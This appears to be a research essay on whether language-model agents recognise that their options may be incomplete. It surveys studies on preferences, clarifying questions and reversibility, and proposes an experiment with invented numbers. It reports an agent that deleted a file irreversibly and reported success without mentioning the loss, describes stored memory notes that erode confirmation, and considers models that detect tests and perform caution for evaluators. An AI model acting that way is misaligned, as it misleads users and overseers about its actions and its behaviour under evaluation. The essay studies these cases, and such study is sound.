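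Exploring is better evidence that an agent is aware of its unawareness than keeping known options open. Suppose an agent has 30 days left, and the best action it knows earns 5 a day. It can spend today exploring, which earns nothing. It thinks an undiscovered action would earn 8 a day. Finding that action would gain it 3 a day for 29 days, or 87 in total, so it should explore only if it thinks the chance of success is above 5/87, or about 6 percent. An agent that was sure its list of actions was complete would never explore, because it would lose today's 5 and expect to gain nothing.

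However, in this model the designers supply both the explore action and the chance of a discovery, so exploring shows that the agent is using the numbers it was given. To learn whether an agent has come to suspect on its own that its list is incomplete, we need an agent whose designers didn't build in that suspicion.

### What researchers have measured in language models

A language model learns from a vast amount of text and from further training, without being given a list of states or a table of utilities. We therefore have to infer what it foresees from its behaviour, as we do with people.

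This is harder if the agent's choices are inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) tested whether models' choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses *x* over *y* 70 percent of the time and *y* over *z* 60 percent of the time, it should choose *x* over *z* at least 70 percent of the time. The study reports significant violations for every combination of model and dataset.

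A list of tastes may still explain the choices. Suppose a model has three equally likely tastes, which rank the options *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* from best to worst. It will choose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, each two thirds of the time. The choices go in a circle even though each taste is consistent. Ahn and Sarver also assume that an agent's taste varies from one choice to the next, so a model like this could fit their theory. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise notes that varying answers don't by themselves show irrationality, but we need to decide how often a model must choose an option before we say that it prefers it.

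The order of the options may also affect an agent's choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model indifferent between two options should choose each half the time, if it isn't biased towards the first. Such a bias would be a problem for menu experiments, which depend on knowing when an agent is indifferent to an extra option.

These experiments asked models to choose between single options, as did *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tested whether models satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries. We can't infer from these choices whether a model prefers a larger menu.

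Clarifying questions are closer to keeping options open, because an agent that asks before acting puts off a choice until it knows more. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 had on average already taken 43 percent of its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had taken 50 percent. All three models are now out of date, so the differences between them matter more than the exact percentages.

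We can't conclude that GPT-5.2 was more aware of what it didn't know, because the other models may have noticed the gaps and guessed. A question may also show only that the agent has foreseen several answers, as in "Do you mean the January report or the February one?" An agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" may suspect it has missed something, but it may also just be being polite.

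Training also affects how often a model asks for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that language models often settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question. When prompted to ask for clarification, the models either did so every time or asked vague questions that didn't help. Li and colleagues then trained a model with two rewards, one for asking when the question was ambiguous and one for asking something whose answer made the correct response more likely. A model trained this way may ask a good question because training rewarded it for asking, much as the delivery robot goes round the vase because of the penalty.

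Evidence on irreversible actions is also mixed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive one file and then delete everything in the folder. It deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. The model may not have considered that the instruction could be a mistake, or it may have considered this and obeyed anyway.

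Some agents take reversibility into account. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which an agent could act on a request, such as a cancellation, even though the user might have meant a different match. In one version of the task, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was made reversible. We would expect this from an agent that wants to be able to correct a mistake. But the agent only had to consider that the user might have meant the other match, so it didn't need to suspect anything it couldn't name.

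An agent's caution can also depend on what a user told it earlier. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a minor file and says it needn't check first. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action to confirmation, even for irreversible actions. The agent's later task is to remove a faulty step from a storage system, which might leave the system less secure. Without the note, the agent did nothing unsafe in ten runs, and in the run shown it asked for confirmation. The note contains nothing about storage systems, so if an agent with the note stops asking, it isn't because it foresees more.

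### How we could put the contingent-plan test to a model

Piermont's test checks whether an agent would pay to choose later even if it could write any contingent plan. MSIAM's *Unforeseen contingencies in Human and Machine Learning*, a project description from a master's programme in applied mathematics in Grenoble, proposes developing a theory of unforeseen contingencies and testing it on people and AI algorithms, but reports no results. The rest of this section is also a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

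Suppose a language-model agent looks after a website, and an update will run overnight. The update may succeed, fail or stop halfway. The agent can write a script now that assigns one of several listed repairs to each case. Or it can give up some points from its task score to be woken in the morning and choose a repair then. The script is a contingent plan, and the most points the agent will give up measures how much it values choosing later.

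Language models may not be good at naming a price, so it would be better to infer one from many choices. We could run hundreds of copies of the agent and vary the charge for being woken. If half of them choose to be woken when it costs 2 points, we would estimate the price at 2. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a similar method to infer what a model would pay for various hotel features from its choices between hotels.

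Each copy would also see a log of ten earlier nights, in one of three versions that match the three groups in the experiment proposed for people. In the first, the listed repairs were always the only ones. In the second, an unlisted repair tool turned up on two nights and was worth 10 points more than the best listed repair. In the third, the tool was available just as often but was on the list from the start. An agent that expects surprises to continue at the same rate should pay up to 2 points to be woken in the second version and nothing in the others. Other explanations predict different patterns:

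| What drives the choice | Complete list | New tool appeared twice | Same tool, listed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion that the list is incomplete | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Trained caution about acting unsupervised | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubt that the script will run correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction to alarming words in the second log | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first and last rows are identical, so we would have to rewrite the logs in several ways and put the same alarming words in all three. We should also swap the order in which the agent sees the two choices. The script must not be able to call another language model to make the decision, since that would let the agent choose later without paying for it.

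If trained caution raises the price equally in every version, we can easily control for it by comparing versions. But training may have made the model careful specifically when a log contains surprises. The model would then pass the test, and we would have to decide whether this habit counts as awareness of unawareness. It would count under Kreps's approach, which uses only behaviour as evidence.

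Imitation makes a model's statements less informative than its choices. Many people in its training text say that nobody can think of everything, so a model may say this too and still pay nothing to be woken. We could check whether its price changes with the evidence. If the new tool turned up on four nights instead of two, the price should rise from 2 points to 4. A model that only repeats cautious phrases might write the same warnings in both cases without changing its price. If the price changes with the evidence across many different tasks, whether the agent learned this by imitating people matters less for predicting its behaviour.

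The choice is harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. It may choose to be woken because it thinks the testers want to see caution. It also has good reason to suspect a hidden option, because testers do hide things. The test would then create the suspicion it was supposed to measure, perhaps even in the version with a complete list. We could disguise the choice by placing it among dozens of ordinary maintenance tasks, but we couldn't be sure that the model hadn't noticed the test.

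A price of zero also wouldn't show that the model thinks its list is complete. The model might be what *Open-minded updatelessness* calls "closed-mindedly updateless", meaning it sticks to its current plan and ignores anything it becomes aware of later.

Copies would also make it easier to find what a model has overlooked without realizing it, by comparing its ranking of menus with later choices, as Ahn and Sarver do. One copy's surprising choice can't affect how another copy ranks the menus. We could ask one set of copies in the evening which repairs they would pay to keep available, and let a fresh set choose a repair in the morning. Suppose the evening copies would pay nothing to keep the option of restoring last week's version of the site, but 30 of 100 morning copies choose it, even after we make it slightly worse. Then the evening copies must have overlooked a reason to restore the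 old version or given it no weight.
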